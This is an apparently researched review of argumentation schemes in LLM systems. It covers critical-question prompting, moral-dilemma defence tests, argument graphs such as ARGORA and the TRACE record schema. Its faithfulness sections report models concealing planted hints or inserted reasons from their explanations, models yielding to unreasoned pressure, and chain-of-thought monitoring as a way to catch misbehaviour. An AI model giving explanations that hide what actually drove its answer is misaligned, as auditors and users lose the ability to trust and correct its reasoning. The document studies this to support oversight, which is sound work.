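The model first writes a plan for solving the problem, without giving an answer, and then answers the eight questions about the plan. If at least seven answers are yes, it follows the plan to solve the problem. Otherwise it writes a new plan. After five failures, five yes answers are enough, and after ten the model uses its latest plan regardless of the answers.

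This pass mark fits badly with the theory behind critical questions. For Walton, a single question that nobody can answer makes an argument default. Here a plan can pass even if one of the model's own answers was that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. An auditor would need to know how many questions failed, which ones, and whether the model had run out of attempts.

Castagna and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 reasoning and 20 mathematics questions. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10. The method beat direct answers and chain of thought in 18 of 20 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one, with an average gain of about 5%. With two of the models, the researchers also tried the plan without the questions:

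| Model and subject | Direct answer | Plan only | Plan and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, reasoning | 8.05 | 8.30 | 8.40 |
| Llama 3.1, mathematics | 8.95 | 9.25 | 9.55 |
| Nemotron, reasoning | 6.75 | 6.85 | 7.30 |
| Nemotron, mathematics | 8.75 | 9.00 | 9.15 |

On average, the plan accounts for almost half of the gain and the questions for the rest. But the samples are tiny. The last 0.1 in the first row is two points spread over 20 answers. The version with questions could also write up to ten plans, so some of its advantage may come from the extra attempts.

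Castagna and colleagues noticed that the method never produced an answer the model couldn't have given without it. The questions made a right answer more likely if the model could already produce it, but they did not supply missing knowledge. The same limit would apply in the blue inhaler example, where a model that lacks information about the inhaler's purpose could mistakenly report that its plan is consistent with established knowledge.

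### Schemes or more computation

Extra computation helps language models even when they exchange no arguments. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a test with 23 models in which three agents debated for three rounds. The debates beat single answers on three of four tasks, but they had no advantage over a majority vote among nine independent answers from the same model, and the vote did better on a test of common sense. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a Qwen model that debated hard arithmetic problems got 58.8% right, while copies that corrected their own work in isolation got 61.0% with less than a third of the text.

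None of these debates used argumentation schemes, so they don't show that ArgMed-Agents would lose its lead. But they do show that Hong and colleagues would still need to compare it with a majority vote over as many direct answers as the same amount of computation could produce.

Some newer agent systems use schemes for other purposes, so they don't fill this gap. In *R-Debater* (2025), one agent labels the schemes in each turn of a debate and gives a short reason for each label. *CAF-Gen* (2026) uses several agents to turn simple annotations of student essays into Carneades models, with schemes and standards of proof. *From Diagnosis to Redesign* (2026) describes a system for marking essays in which separate agents supply the claim, grounds, warrant and rebuttal of Toulmin's model before a judge sets the score. Giving the warrant its own agent ensures that the record contains one, but the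 judge may still base the score on something else.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) comes closest to a fair test of a scheme. Its systems recommend treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A model writes arguments for and against each of nine treatments and estimates their strength, and a formula combines these estimates into a score. The optional scheme adds three questions: does the patient have any contraindications, do guidelines show a net benefit, and is there a better alternative? The researchers tested every version of the systems with and without the scheme on 360 invented patients. They determined the right recommendations using rules that an oncologist had reviewed.

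Four of the pairs wrote new arguments for each patient and used almost exactly the same amount of text with the scheme as without it:

| Model | Starting score for a treatment | Recommendations matched, without and with the scheme | Ranking score, without and with the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Neutral | 86.1%, 86.8% | 0.974, 0.963 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Model's estimate | 84.3%, 84.4% | 0.972, 0.971 |
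| Qwen3-30B | Neutral | 83.7%, 86.2% | 0.975, 0.974 |
| Qwen3-30B | Model's estimate | 82.2%, 84.2% | 0.982, 0.980 |

The scheme made the systems slightly better at deciding whether to recommend each treatment and slightly worse at ranking the treatments. Its effects varied more in the other eight pairs, where one version's matches rose from 44% to 69% and another's fell from 85% to 70%. Those versions build one set of arguments per treatment and reuse it for every patient, so one poor set can worsen the results for all of them. Across all 12 pairs, the scheme improved the recommendations in ten and worsened the ranking in ten.

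These small gains are the best evidence so far that a scheme adds something beyond extra computation. They don't show that using arguments works better than asking the model directly, because gpt-oss-20b matched 87.8% of the recommendations without any arguments, more than any of its initial argument-based versions did.

Some evidence supports using a solver. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) gave the same arguments, without schemes, to a formula and to a language model acting as judge. The formula predicted 78.4% of outcomes correctly and the judge 75.1%, even though the judge could see the whole graph. But this formula weighs numerical strengths. When they instead used a grounded extension to advise the language model, which is closer to the ArgMed-Agents approach, the score was 75.4%, hardly better than the judge's.

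Another advantage of written arguments is that people can correct them. Dejl and colleagues looked at one patient for whom a version with the scheme had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. They adjusted the strengths of the arguments about one treatment and clarified two definitions that the model used when reading patients' notes. Because the system reuses its arguments, these changes raised the share of matched recommendations across all the patients from 80.1% to 87.8%. ArgMed-Agents writes its arguments from scratch for each question, so a doctor who added the missing argument about the inhaler would have to add it again for the next patient.

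## Does the stated argument match the reasoning? A 2026 test of nine models

ArgMed-Agents has a model question its own arguments before it settles on a treatment. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (September 2026), Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert question the model after it decides. A model gives its verdict on a moral dilemma, a judge model names the argumentation scheme used, and the first model then answers that scheme's critical questions. The researchers do this separately for the reasoning the model wrote before its verdict and the justification it gave the reader. They can then compare how well the model defends each text and whether both use the same kind of argument.

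### Scoring a defence without an answer key

Suppose a woman with dementia asks her care worker every day where her husband is. He died years ago. Thoughtful people disagree about whether the care worker should tell her that he is dead, so nobody can mark a model's answer right or wrong.

This is a problem for AI debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Researchers have validated debate on reading comprehension, mathematics and coding, where they can check whether it leads judges to the right answer. In these tests one debater has to defend the wrong answer, and Henselmans and colleagues point out that this debater is less persuasive and prone to concede. The question about the care worker has no right or wrong answer, so researchers can't check the judge's decision or assign the debaters'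 sides in the same way.

Henselmans and colleagues therefore score a model's defence of its verdict instead of the verdict itself. A model can get full marks for telling the woman the truth or for gently changing the subject. However, they have no outside check on the scores. Debate researchers can discover that judges are persuaded by confident nonsense, because the judges then pick wrong answers. Henselmans and colleagues can only check whether the judges agree with each other, and two judges who both overrate confident prose would agree.

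### The protocol

The 200 dilemmas come from the most ambiguous part of MoralChoice, a collection of moral scenarios. MoralChoice supplies two possible actions for each scenario, but the researchers left these out so that the models had to write their own verdicts. The test has four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning, then its verdict and a justification.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, names the most prominent scheme in the text. It chooses from 13 of Walton's schemes, or from about 45 others if none of those fits. It then rewords the scheme's critical questions to suit the dilemma.
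3. The model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each score the answers.

If a model argued that the truth would distress the woman, the judge might ask how likely this is and whether lying to her could also have bad consequences.

The judges use three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier. The premises of a good argument are acceptable (reasonable to believe), relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to support it. The judges score every answer on each criterion as not met (0), partly met (0.5) or fully met (1), then score the defence as a whole in the same way. A defence fails if it gets a 0 on any criterion. The judges also rate whether the model kept to its position, but this doesn't count towards failure.

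Steps 2 to 4 take place separately for the reasoning and the justification. A person affected by the decision would read and challenge the justification. If the model decided on other grounds, they would be challenging the wrong argument.

Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges would have given 7,200 scored cells. OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, which removed 400 cells, and refusals and processing errors removed another 22, leaving 6,778. The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and people settled the other 352. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds because only 18.2% of cells were failures, so two judges who failed defences at random at that rate would agree about 70% of the time.

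### Which defences failed

| Model | Form of the reasoning | Failed | Average score | Same scheme in both texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Encrypted | 1.0% | 0.89 | Unknown |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model's own text | 3.3% | 0.80 | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Model's own text | 4.3% | 0.79 | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | Model's own text | 7.5% | 0.80 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Provider's summary | 10.3% | 0.75 | 79.5% |
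| Kimi K2.6 | Model's own text | 11.3% | 0.83 | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | Written on request | 12.8% | 0.74 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | Written on request | 50.6% | 0.71 | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Provider's summary | 54.8% | 0.79 | 62.5% |

Claude and Llama produced about two-thirds of all failures. Llama's results are partly due to formatting errors, because it often didn't use the required answer format and the software then treated its whole response as reasoning.

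Claude failed almost 13 times as often as DeepSeek but had the same average score, since a single 0 fails a defence. Most of Claude's zeros were for sufficiency, meaning the judges didn't think the defence as a whole gave enough support. They found its individual answers easy to believe, scoring them about 0.95 for acceptability, while every other model except GPT-5.4 scored between 0.72 and 0.88.

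Hedging probably explains part of this. "The truth might distress her" is easier to accept than "the truth will distress her", but it is a weaker reason to keep quiet. Defences with low scores for grounds weren't noticeably shorter than the rest, but they contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps" (13.4 per thousand against 8.8) and were more likely to contain an expression of doubt, such as "I think" or "unclear" (27% against 19%). These figures can't show whether hedging lowered the scores or whether models hedge when their arguments are already weak. The word counts also include uses of "may" and "could" that express no doubt.

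Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the models defend their reasoning well, but every model's average is inflated because almost every answer got full marks for relevance. The typical defence dealt with the questions only partly. For the sufficiency of the whole defence, only GPT-5.4 scored above 0.6, and Mistral, Llama and Claude scored below 0.5.

Claude and GPT-5.4 were both judges as well as models under test, but neither seems to have favoured itself much. Claude had the most failures, and GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences for insufficiency about as often as Claude did. GPT-5.4 had the fewest failures, and the two judges disagreed about only 0.5% of its defences. However, they disagreed about 29% of Claude's defences, so some of the answers they failed were different even though their failure rates were similar.

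The researchers also see the results as evidence against the suspicion, raised by Haas and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026, that models only imitate moral reasoning. They argue that a shallow imitation should collapse under questioning, and the models' reasoning didn't. This rules out a poor imitation, but a good one could also withstand questioning. Barristers defend positions they didn't choose, and models may be able to do the same. A useful control would be to assign models verdicts they hadn't reached and see whether they defended these equally well.

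*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives some grounds for the suspicion. The 13 models it tested nearly always used the language of the highest stages in a standard theory of moral development, regardless of model size or prompt. Some of them chose actions that did not match their stated justifications.

### Is giving ground a fault?

Suppose the judge asks whether the woman with dementia would have wanted to know the truth. The model replies that if she had always insisted on honesty, the case for changing the subject would be weaker. This answer is sensible, but it narrows the original claim and may lower the model's score.

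Most of the failures were of this kind. The models contradicted themselves or abandoned their argument in only 144 cells (2.1%), all of which also failed for sufficiency. Much more often, they kept the verdict and added qualifications. Henselmans and colleagues describe this as evasion rather than principled concession, citing Walton and Krabbe's view that an arguer who avoids commitment whenever things get difficult makes dialogue pointless. But they acknowledge that their scoring doesn't separate justified qualifications from evasive ones. They also searched the defences for phrases such as "you're right", but 96.7% contained none, so the search didn't settle the question either.

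Walton and Krabbe think an arguer who never retracts is just as bad. The agent at the water main should withdraw its order once it learns that technicians are recalibrating the sensor, and a test that rewarded it for keeping the order in place would favor the wrong agent.

The key test is whether a model yields to good objections more readily than to bad ones. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested something close to this with nine older models, including GPT-4o. They told the models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without giving a reason. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers when pushed towards the right answer and gave up 31.8% of their right answers when pushed towards a wrong one. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%.

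Kim and Flanigan conclude that models yield to pressure on moral questions whether it pushes them toward the right answer or the wrong one. However, the models initially scored 50.3% on these two-option questions, no better than guessing by the benchmark's standard. A model that is guessing has no basis for distinguishing good pressure from bad. The experiment also used appeals to authority and popularity without supporting reasons, whereas a critical question can give a model a reason to reconsider.

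A test like the one with the indoor and grey cats would suit the dilemmas and needs no answer key. A model's verdict should be affected by a relevant detail, such as a letter in which the woman asked always to hear the truth, but not by an irrelevant one, such as the colour of her bedroom.

### A small advantage for the reasoning

The reasoning was slightly easier to defend than the justification, even though the model wrote the justification for a reader. Across 3,182 pairs, the reasoning scored 0.035 higher for the acceptability of individual answers, 0.027 higher for their grounds and 0.023 higher for the sufficiency of the whole defence. Scores were given in steps of 0.5, so an advantage of 0.027 is equivalent to about one answer in 18 scoring one step higher.

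The detailed results include exceptions to the claim in the paper's abstract that the reasoning did better on every model and every criterion. Claude's individual answers were slightly more acceptable when it defended its justification (0.95 against 0.94), and GLM's defences of its justification were slightly more sufficient (0.55 against 0.54).

The comparison is also uneven. A model usually can't see its earlier reasoning, so the researchers pasted it back in before asking questions about it. The model therefore had both texts when answering questions about its reasoning, but only the justification when defending the justification. For most models, the reasoning was also 1.5 to 5 times as long as the justification.

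Henselmans and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that length doesn't explain the advantage. GLM had the longest reasoning relative to its justification but the smallest advantage on the whole-defence scores. Claude's reasoning, in the form available to them, was shorter than its justification and still scored higher overall. This is fair evidence about length, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from having a second text. They acknowledge this and suggest pasting the justification back in too. Until someone runs that test, the extra material could account for an advantage this small.

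The providers of Claude and Gemini supplied only summaries of the models' reasoning. The paper cites research by Panfilov and colleagues showing that such summaries can misrepresent the reasoning. The results for these two models therefore compare the justifications with the summaries, not with the reasoning itself. GPT-5.4 gave the best-defended justifications, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare them with its reasoning because outsiders have only the justifications.

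### Does a different scheme mean a different reason?

Claude gave the reasoning and the justification the same scheme label on 58% to 80% of dilemmas, depending on the model. The mismatches on the rest don't establish that the models misstated their reasons, because Claude might label the same text differently on a second reading, and the paper doesn't measure how often that would happen. One judge labelled each text, and the researchers report no repeat labels and no comparison with human labels.

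The missing figure, how often two readings of the same text agree, limits how high the match rate can be. If two readings agreed 80% of the time, a model that never changed its argument would also match about 80% of the time, which is roughly the rate for five of the eight models. If repeat readings always agreed, those five models switched schemes on about a fifth of the dilemmas.

Earlier work suggests that the labels could be inconsistent. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) reports that 37.1% of the political arguments in one of Walton's own studies fitted none of the fourteen schemes chosen for it, and that other researchers found the schemes ambiguous to apply. Models may be more consistent than people. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) had models rate the quality of arguments three times, and the repeat ratings agreed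 with one another much more closely than human raters did. That study concerned quality rather than schemes, but the 2026 researchers could easily have run the same check.

Value-based practical reasoning, a close relative of PARMA's scheme for actions, accounts for about 72% of the labels on reasoning and 67% of those on justifications. A piece of reasoning and an unrelated justification would therefore get the same label about half the time. The average match rate, also 72%, is well above this, but many of the matches would have occurred by chance.

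Random labelling errors should affect both kinds of text equally, so they can't explain everything. Argument from consequences rose from about 8% of the labels on reasoning to about 16% on justifications, so the texts seem to differ. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models recast their reasons as consequences because consequences are easier to defend in a short text. Someone who reads only the justifications would then think models care more about consequences, relative to values and rules, than their reasoning suggests.

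Even when the scheme really does change between the reasoning and the justification, the reason may stay the same. Suppose the model reasons that kindness matters more than honesty here, because the truth would make the woman grieve again every day, but tells the reader only about the grief. A judge could reasonably label the reasoning as value-based and the justification as an argument from consequences. But the justification is an enthymeme, the same argument with the value left unstated.

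The reasoning and the stated argument can also match in scheme but give different reasons. If the model had reasoned from kindness but justified the verdict by loyalty to the woman's family, both texts could count as value-based practical reasoning. To detect the difference, the judge would have to compare the values and premises as well as the scheme's name.

The spread between models also reflects how the researchers obtained the reasoning. Llama, which had formatting trouble, had the lowest match, followed by Claude, whose reasoning was summarized, and Mistral, which wrote its reasoning on request. The models whose own reasoning text was available all fall between 77% and 79%. Gemini is an exception, since its reasoning was also summarized but it had the highest match.

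### Planting a reason and looking for it

All these comparisons are between two texts, neither of which necessarily explains the verdict. Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by adding something that could influence the answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the answer changes to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

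In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this method to a 2023 study by Turpin, Michael and colleagues, which found that irrelevant features of a prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert, changed models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

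In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues changed a model's reasoning instead of the question. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. They changed 24% to 20% partway through the model's working. The model carried on to 6%, which wasn't one of the answer options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on its written steps.

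Models depended on their written reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. Cutting the reasoning short changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that this measure closely tracks a model's accuracy, which makes it hard to interpret. A model that can answer a science question without written reasoning will give the same answer even if that reasoning is altered.

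Young repeated the hint test with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The models mentioned between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced their answers, so the low figures from 2025 don't hold for reasoning models in general. The 12 models mentioned 53.9% of the influential hints that appealed to a user's or expert's opinion, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. These rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

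Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked separately at the reasoning and the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning leaves it out | 0.5% | 11.8% |

This is a much better reason than the mismatched schemes to examine reasoning and justification separately, because the researcher knows which hint was planted. In more than half the cases, a reader of the answer alone would have missed an influence that the reasoning mentioned. The figures are rough, though. Young searched for keywords, and some of them, such as "source" and "pattern", can appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. Some models may also have chosen the hinted option through an ordinary mistake.

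*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasons into models' reasoning traces. For a question to which Einstein was an expected answer, the researchers inserted the thought that the model should avoid him because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. As the title indicates, such insertions changed the outputs, but the models didn't disclose them. An auditor who could read the traces would have found the true reason there, but not in the model's explanation.

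OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also argues that monitoring a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Reasoning can be useful evidence even when it is incomplete.

### Good arguments that decide nothing

A text can also mention a reason that made no difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the influence of each step of a model's reasoning. They stopped the model after each step, had it finish the problem 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They counted a step as influential if it caused a lasting change of more than 10 percentage points in that rate.

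In one geometry problem, the model twice raised the possibility, in similar words, that it had made an error. The first instance changed nothing, but after the second, which concerned the coordinates of a particular point, its chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. Judge models that read the reasoning were poor at identifying the influential steps. Even the best scored only a ninth to a sixth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed.

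Du and colleagues also tried 100 moral anecdotes in which most readers had blamed the narrator. Without a hint, a small Qwen model sided with the narrator on 37% of them, and 58% of its responses contained at least one influential step. When a hint suggested that the narrator was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time. Only 15% of its responses then contained an influential step, so the hint had usually determined the verdict before the reasoning began.

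This result comes from one small model, and the measure can count a step as uninfluential even when the argument needs it, if the model would have produced a similar step every time. But with the hint, the model was still writing out reasons after its verdict was nearly certain.

The same thing could happen in the case of the woman with dementia. Suppose her daughter asks the model the question and mentions that the family would rather nobody told her mother. The model recommends changing the subject, arguing that the truth would cause fresh grief every day, and it answers every critical question well.

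If the daughter's remark decided the verdict, the woman's grief was a good reason that didn't produce the decision, like the pressure reading given for the night-time order to shut valve 4. The remark might also have influenced the verdict without becoming a step in the argument. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint slightly biases many sentences and the effect builds up, in which case no single sentence would look wrong. To detect that, an auditor would have to ask the question again several times without the remark.

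## Keeping a record of reasons: argument graphs and the TRACE schema

An auditor can ask the model about the woman with dementia again without her daughter's remark only if someone recorded the remark. Two recent designs specify what a system of agents should record. In *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2026), agents write an ordinary report, and other programs convert it into a graph of statements that support or attack one another. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a form with fields for the claim, evidence, warrant, challenges and verdict, and requires a completed form before the system makes any lasting change.

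### From a risk report to a graph

Cakar and Kristensson point out that people can't inspect one another's brains, but still accept decisions when the arguments for them hold up. They want to judge AI systems the same way, by checking the argument rather than what happened inside the model. Their approach therefore leaves out the last item on the audit list by design.

Their agents assess risks with the Structured What-If Technique, in which a panel of specialists works through what could go wrong with a system. A pair of agents picks the panel, usually five to eight experts, and a coordinator decides who writes next and reviews each contribution. The text then goes through four steps:

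1. A version of GPT-4.1-mini, trained for the task, picks out the individual claims and premises.
2. A much smaller model, ModernBERT, reads these statements in pairs and labels each pair as support, attack or neither.
3. The program adds a list of facts from the user. Facts can attack statements, but statements can't attack facts.
4. A solver searches for large sets of statements that hold together. The coordinator receives a list of statements under attack and asks an expert to deal with them.

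The solver uses bipolar assumption-based argumentation ("bipolar" means that the graph contains both support and attack). Every statement is an assumption, which the solver may accept unless something counts against it. An acceptable set must defend itself, like the admissible sets in ProCLAIM, and must also include everything its members support.

In the one coordinator's reply that Cakar and Kristensson print, the weak points include inaccurate clocks and events processed in the wrong order. The coordinator asks an expert in real-time computing to add a backup for the master clock, among other safeguards. A simplified version of this risk has three statements:

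- O: the system will process events in the right order.
- K: the clocks on all the devices agree.
- F, a fact: a test last week found two of the clocks three seconds apart.

K supports O, and F attacks K. F is a fact, so nothing can attack it, and K is rejected. Under the standard rules, O is still accepted because it is an assumption in its own right and nothing attacks it. The solver therefore accepts {F, O}, and the assumption that events will be in the right order remains even though the only reason for it was rejected. The coordinator's list would include the attack on K, but someone who read only the accepted statements would miss the problem.

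If F is instead the fact that some events arrived out of order, it attacks O. Since anyone who accepts K must also accept O, the solver rejects K too. But the clocks may agree perfectly, and a slow network may have caused the wrong order.

### What the scores measure

Cakar and Kristensson tested the first two steps on existing datasets and scored both with F1, which combines the share of a system's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it found.

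| Task | Texts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Find claims and premises, scored word by word | Student essays | 94.4% |
| Find claims and premises, with exact boundaries | Student essays | 87.0% |
| Label pairs, with GPT-4.1 | Short argumentative texts | 81% |
| Label pairs, with ModernBERT | Short argumentative texts | 79% |

These are good scores for reading arguments, but neither dataset contains risk assessments. ModernBERT, the model in the working system, also missed about 30% of the attacks in its test. Missing an attack is the more dangerous error here because it makes a statement look safer than it is.

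False links could be a problem too. ModernBERT linked about 19% of the unrelated pairs in its test. The coordinator's reply mentions a statement numbered 512, and comparing 512 statements in both directions takes 261,632 classifications. Distant pairs should be easier to classify, but even a 1% error rate would add about 2,600 false links if the program compared every pair. The program can instead compare only statements in nearby sections.

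The researchers also planted facts that contradicted statements they had chosen from a risk report, and the program found the contradictions. They don't report how many other statements it wrongly flagged. They also don't compare the agents' assessments with those of human specialists or check whether the risks were real. If the agents had missed the main hazard, even a perfect graph of their report would omit it.

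### Weighted graphs

Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARGORA*, build the graph from the discussion itself. Several expert models each give an answer, along with arguments for and against it, and an orchestrator model gives every statement a starting score between 0 and 1. A formula then combines the scores. In the default version, the supporters' strengths s₁, s₂ and so on give a total of s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, and the attackers' strengths give a total a in the same way. A claim with starting score b then has this strength:

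- b + (1 − b)(s − a), if the support is stronger
- b − b(a − s), if the attack is stronger

In one test, the system had to decide whether a report of a ransomware attack by a criminal group called BlackSuit was genuine. Three copies of a small Qwen model correctly classified it as fabricated, partly because the address of the ransom website contained the victim's name and the timing was odd. The following scores are invented to show the calculation. The claim that the report is fabricated starts at 0.5, the address scores 0.6, the timing scores 0.5, and an objection that the report is detailed and coherent scores 0.4.

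1. The support is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8.
2. The claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7.
3. Without the address, it would be 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.55.
4. Without the timing, it would be 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6.
5. Without the objection, it would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

The objection had the most influence on the result, which changes by 0.2 without it. Of the two reasons for calling the report fabricated, the address mattered more. ARGORA deletes links in this way to find the decisive arguments. An auditor can trust this test to show how the arguments affected the formula's output, but the starting scores come from a language model, and the recorded reasons may not be what produced them.

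A single copy of the Qwen model, the much larger GPT-OSS 120B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro all wrongly called the report genuine. The comparison is encouraging, but it covers only one report, and a system that called every report fabricated would also have passed.

On standard benchmarks, the researchers compared ARGORA with single answers and with majority votes among three answers, all from GPT-4o-mini:

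| Benchmark | Single direct answer | Best simpler method | ARGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 60.4% | 61.8% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 79.6% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.2% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 39.4% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 61.2% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| MuSR, object placement | 52.3% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
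| MuSR, team allocation | 53.6% | 54.8% | 56.4% |

ARGORA won on four benchmarks, tied on one and lost on the other two, one by three questions and the other by one. The votes were a weak baseline, though. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to 0, so the three voters probably agreed most of the time.

ARGORA can edit its argument graph to fit a conclusion reached another way, which should worry an auditor. The orchestrator also picks its own answer without seeing the graph. If that answer differs from the graph's and the orchestrator's confidence is high enough, the program looks for a link whose deletion would make the graph produce the orchestrator's answer. ARGORA's final report does list these overrides, and with the default formula they changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

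*Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) uses the same formula to predict events. Each agent builds its own graph, and a program merges the graphs. News articles often helped individual agents. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the articles raised the accuracy of one version based on Gemma-2 from 68% to 81%.

Merging had mixed results. On questions from another site, Good Judgment Open, agents based on Gemma and Llama-3 scored 57% and 75% alone and 76% together. But when agents based on Mixtral and Llama-3 used news articles and a second layer of arguments, they scored 49% and 75% alone and 37% together. Gorur and colleagues suspect that the second layer often contained irrelevant arguments. All the models were small or are now old.

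### A link without a warrant

The address counts against the ransomware report only if BlackSuit normally keeps victims' names out of its addresses. ARGORA's experts mention this norm in their discussion, but the link in the graph is labelled only "supports".

Suppose an analyst finds several genuine BlackSuit websites with victims' names in their addresses. This undercuts the address as evidence that the report is fabricated. The graph doesn't allow attacks on the links between statements, so the analyst has to attack the statement about the address. An attack with a strength of 0.8 lowers that statement's score from 0.6 to 0.12, which lowers the score of the claim that the report is fabricated from 0.7 to 0.58.

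The drop in the claim's score is reasonable. But the record now gives a score of 0.12 to the statement that the address contains the victim's name, which is plainly true. A later reader may think the analyst disputed the address. An auditor also can't find the other reports that the agents judged by the same bad rule, because the rule has no entry of its own.

Merging graphs causes a related problem. If one agent argues that economists expect an interest-rate cut and another argues that investors expect one, the program may merge the two arguments because their wording is similar. If each argument scores 0.6, together they provide support of 0.84 when kept separate, but only 0.6 when merged. The lower figure is right if the economists were repeating what investors thought, but too low if they had their own evidence. Someone has to know why each group's opinion counts as evidence to tell which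 is the case.

### The TRACE record

Chang and Chang's form, TRACE (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence), has a field for the warrant. They compare a record to an aircraft's flight recorder, which makes an investigation possible but doesn't fly the plane. Before an agent stores a memory or carries out a plan, a program must write a record with a verdict. Other programs then read the record, decide what to do and add their decision to it. They must refuse to act on an incomplete record, and nobody may overwrite an old one. An older standard, the Argument Interchange Format, lets programs exchange argument graphs, and TRACE adds the verdict, failed tests, missing evidence and later revisions.

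The case for keeping a record of reasons begins with the claim that language models do not reason. On this view, a model trained to continue text learns which words go together, and neither writing out steps nor being rewarded for correct answers changes this.

Some evidence suggests that the models do more than imitate reasoning. Chang and Chang themselves cite studies that found signs of forward planning and something like a model of the world inside trained networks. In Lanham and colleagues' experiment, changing one number in a model's working changed its answer, so the answer depended at least partly on the written steps. An unrelated measure, also called *TRACE* and based partly on Toulmin's model, scored the structure of reasoning in 26,300 samples from seven models, and the scores correlated strongly with accuracy. The correlation doesn't prove that the structure produced the answers,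 but it is hard to explain if the models only imitate reasoning.

The schema needs only the authors' weaker claim that, whatever happens inside a model, it provides no warrant that an outsider can check.

### Filling in the warrant

Chang and Chang's main example is an argument that schools should fund music lessons to raise maths scores, because pupils who take music lessons do better in maths. The program that writes the record first tests whether the reason supports the claim on its own. If it doesn't, the program writes the smallest assumption that would connect them and, where possible, asks the argument's author whether they made it. Here the assumption is that music training causes the better scores and that schools should fund whatever causes improvement.

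The record then labels the warrant:

- Stated: it was in the text.
- Elicited: the author supplied or confirmed it when asked.
- Reconstructed: the program supplied it.
- Absent: neither asking nor reconstruction produced one.
- Contradicted: the author's own statements about it conflict.

If the program can't find any plausible link, it rejects the argument. It also calculates a "charity delta", the weighted share of the argument's essential parts that it had to reconstruct.

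These labels would have helped in the example of Mary, where a language model guessed that she was a doctor. TRACE applies them to premises as well as warrants, so an auditor would have seen that the program had supplied the premise about her profession. The label "elicited" is less reliable when the argument's author is another model, because its reply may confirm an assumption it never used. The warrant would then count in the argument's favour.

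Next, the program identifies the argumentation schemes and loads their critical questions. The argument about music infers a cause from a correlation, then bases a recommendation on it. Its critical questions include whether family income could explain both the lessons and the scores, whether children who are good at maths are more likely to take up music, and whether maths tutoring would be a better use of the money. The original argument answers none of these. Where a formal test exists, such as a method for deciding whether the data can establish a cause, its result settles the question.

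The program reaches three verdicts:

| Claim | Verdict | What the memory program does |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who take music lessons score higher | Accept, if the data support it | Stores it with that qualification |
| Music lessons would raise scores | Defer until there is evidence such as a randomised trial | Keeps it apart and reopens it if a trial appears |
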